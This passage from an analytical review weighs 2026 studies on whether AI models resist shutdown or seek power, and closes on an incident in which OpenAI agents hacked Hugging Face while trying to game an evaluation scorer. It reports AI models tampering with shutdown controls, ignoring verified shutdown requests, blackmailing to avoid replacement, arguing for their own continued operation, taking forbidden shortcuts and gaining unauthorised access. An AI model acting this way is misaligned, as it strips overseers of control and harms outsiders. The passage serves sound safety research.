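Commenters on the reanalysis disagreed about how worrying this is. One distinguished "narrow" instrumental convergence, where a model resists shutdown because that would stop its current task, from a "general" kind, where training has inclined it to preserve itself whatever it is doing. The commenter thought the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following explained everything in the experiment.

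Another replied that the theory requires only the narrow kind. If a model gets a new goal in every conversation and each time works out that staying on would help, it will keep resisting shutdown without any lasting desire to survive. This is right about the theorems, which apply to a goal that lasts an hour as well as to a permanent one. A narrow incentive that appeared for most tasks would be a case of instrumental convergence.

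The commenters mainly disagreed about control. If users can set a model's goal in words, they can also add a rule that shutdown always takes priority, and the first commenter expected this to work well. The other expected such rules to fail because there are too many undesirable means for anyone to list. One maths test can't settle this, because it contains only one undesirable means and the experimenters knew in advance what it was.

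### Useful and useless shortcuts

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) come closer to the test the framework needs, because they varied whether a forbidden action would help. They gave ten models seven office-like tasks on a computer, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, the model had to cover a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget and could take credits from another team without approval. In another, it could tamper with the controls that were about to switch off the machine it was using. They ran every combination of model, task and version three times, which gives 210 runs per version.

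| Version | Runs in which the model took the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Somebody is watching | 6 |
| Vague rules | 14 |
| Success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The most informative comparison is between the two versions that permit the shortcut. Both have the same rules, so unclear permission can't explain why the count falls from 17 to 1 when the shortcut stops being useful. Imitation doesn't explain it well either, since dramatic language about the stakes made no difference. The models seem to have responded to whether the shortcut would help them finish.

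The models didn't respond very strongly, however. With the official route blocked, a model aiming only to complete its task would have taken the shortcut whenever it could find one, but in 173 of the 210 runs the models didn't take it. GPT-5.5, for example, reported that the budget was still short and left the task incomplete. Across all versions, the models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none. A theorem about the environment alone can't explain these differences, because all ten models faced the same environments.

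Some of the shortcuts are also poor examples of gaining power. Moving money so that an audit passes helps with one task and may be useless for any other. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues didn't vary the agents' final goals, and they acknowledge that evidence that a behavior is useful within a task doesn't establish that agents with different final goals would converge on it.

### Assigned goals

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute did vary goals. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces where a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of these workplaces independently and collected 628,653 samples. In most workplaces, the system prompt assigned either one of eight goals, such as business results, ethics or safety,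 or no goal.

Giving a model a goal, or putting its goal in conflict with its employer's, had some of the largest effects. In 92 per cent of the cases where either feature had a clear effect, it increased the disapproved behaviour. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the behaviour would work also made little difference. For example, one version made withholding an email pointless because the user was due to meet the recipient later that day. Järviniemi and colleagues interpret this as some evidence that the models weren't strongly driven by consequences.

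The two studies made actions useless in different ways, so this result may not contradict the drop from 17 shortcuts to 1. Järviniemi and colleagues thought their changes were fairly subtle, so a model may not have noticed the meeting in the calendar. The disapproved behaviour in their study was also often an omission, such as failing to report a security incident. A model can omit something through confusion or carelessness, whereas taking credits from another team requires deliberate action.

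The study's main analysis compares having a stated goal with having none, whereas the framework requires the test described at the start of this section, which counts how many goals lead a model to keep its options open. Järviniemi and colleagues also adjusted the workplaces until bad behaviour appeared, since their first versions typically produced none, so the absolute rates mean little. They say their work gives no direct evidence on instrumental convergence, because they had no explicit account of what each model believed or was trying to achieve. The goal in a prompt, like a training reward, may also differ from the goal the model has.

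### Stopping in the middle of ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) looked for resistance in more ordinary settings. In *ShutdownMod*, they inserted a shutdown request at various points in recorded sessions of programming and other computer work. They tested seven models 63,000 times. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. They failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent in conversations with real developers.

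Without the signature check, the rates were much higher for some models. On the command-line tasks, the rate rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0 to 23 per cent for Fable 5. Ignoring an unverified request can be sensible, because outsiders may plant false instructions in the files that an agent reads. When Biyani and colleagues planted 32 false shutdown requests per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of them, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none. A high rate of "resistance" may therefore partly reflect caution about who is giving the orders.

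Caution doesn't explain every failure to comply, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish or submit their work. On the first set of programming tasks, failures rose from 0.3 per cent early in a session to 1.2 per cent near the end, when the models' output more often described the work as nearly finished. There is no obvious reason for a general tendency to keep running to grow as the work runs out. On the command-line tasks, failures instead peaked halfway through. But with the signature check available, models in all three settings were most likely to comply when the message said that the task had been cancelled, which removes the reason to finish it.

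In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) gave seven models jobs as system administrators and looked for any attempt to gain more access or resources than a task required. In half of the 2,800 tasks, the prompt threatened to terminate the model if its success rate fell below 70 per cent. A judging model flagged such attempts in 22 of the 1,400 tasks with the threat and 29 of the 1,400 without it, whereas the threat should have led to more attempts if the models valued survival. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these 51 flags, and the corrected rates for individual models ranged from 0 to 5.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, partly because it started on later tasks in the queue before anyone had assigned them, which Azarm and colleagues attribute to hallucination.

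These low rates depend on what counts as seeking power. Azarm and colleagues use a separate category for cases where a model refuses to abandon a task during a security alert. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 60 to 70 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent, even though the alerts contained the correct code. Responses from both models expressed doubt that the alerts were genuine. A similar refusal would have counted as resistance in Palisade's experiment, so comparing the studies' headline percentages makes little sense.

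### Imitation and role-play

Some results are harder to explain as attempts to finish a task. In follow-ups to the blackmail experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic removed the model's explicit goal and told it that its replacement would have exactly the same goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Their stated reasons included distrust of the replacement and the bare claim that self-preservation is critical. Lynch and colleagues thought the cause was probably a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

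An incentive to protect the goal is a poor explanation if the replacement would pursue the same goal, unless the model doubted this. Imitation is more plausible here than in the budget task, because a threatened AI discovering an affair resembles the plot of a thriller. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for self-preservation from this work and one other study as weakly positive, and considers role-play and instruction-following viable alternative explanations. It also notes that the scenario made harmful action the only way for a model to preserve its goal.

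Training text can lead a model to resist shutdown even if the model is never rewarded for surviving. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single replies that explained why shutting the model down would be a loss, citing reasons such as lost context and unfinished work. The trained models also argued for their own continued operation when tested in 36 longer conversations with another AI. The experiment doesn't show how much of an ordinary model's resistance comes from such text, but it means that resistance alone is poor evidence of strategic reasoning.

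*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests for self-preservation by keeping the facts the same and changing the model's role. The model compares two systems, first as the one in use and then as the proposed replacement. The model counts as biased if it recommends keeping the current system in the first role and replacing it in the second. This controls for the merits of the two systems but not for role-play. The test presents the replacement as an advocate for its own installation, so a model that merely argues its assigned side would also reverse its recommendation.

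### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was evaluating them. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. They judged in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats.

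This fits a narrow incentive better than a general drive for power. The agents gained access that nobody had given them, but they apparently wanted it for the sake of a score. The roughly 1,200 agents that took part in the unsanctioned communication shared a message board and could copy each other's ideas, so they are closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones. They were also all working on the same evaluation, so the incident doesn't show what they would have done with other goals.

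A narrow incentive was still enough to cause serious harm to an outsider. It is also unclear whether the agents worked out that cheating would help or had learned to cheat from earlier rewards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine, among other questions, whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged the misbehaviour. If the agents learned to cheat in training, developers could start by changing what they reward. But a similar incentive could arise wherever fooling the scorer is easier than doing the task well if the agents worked it out for themselves.
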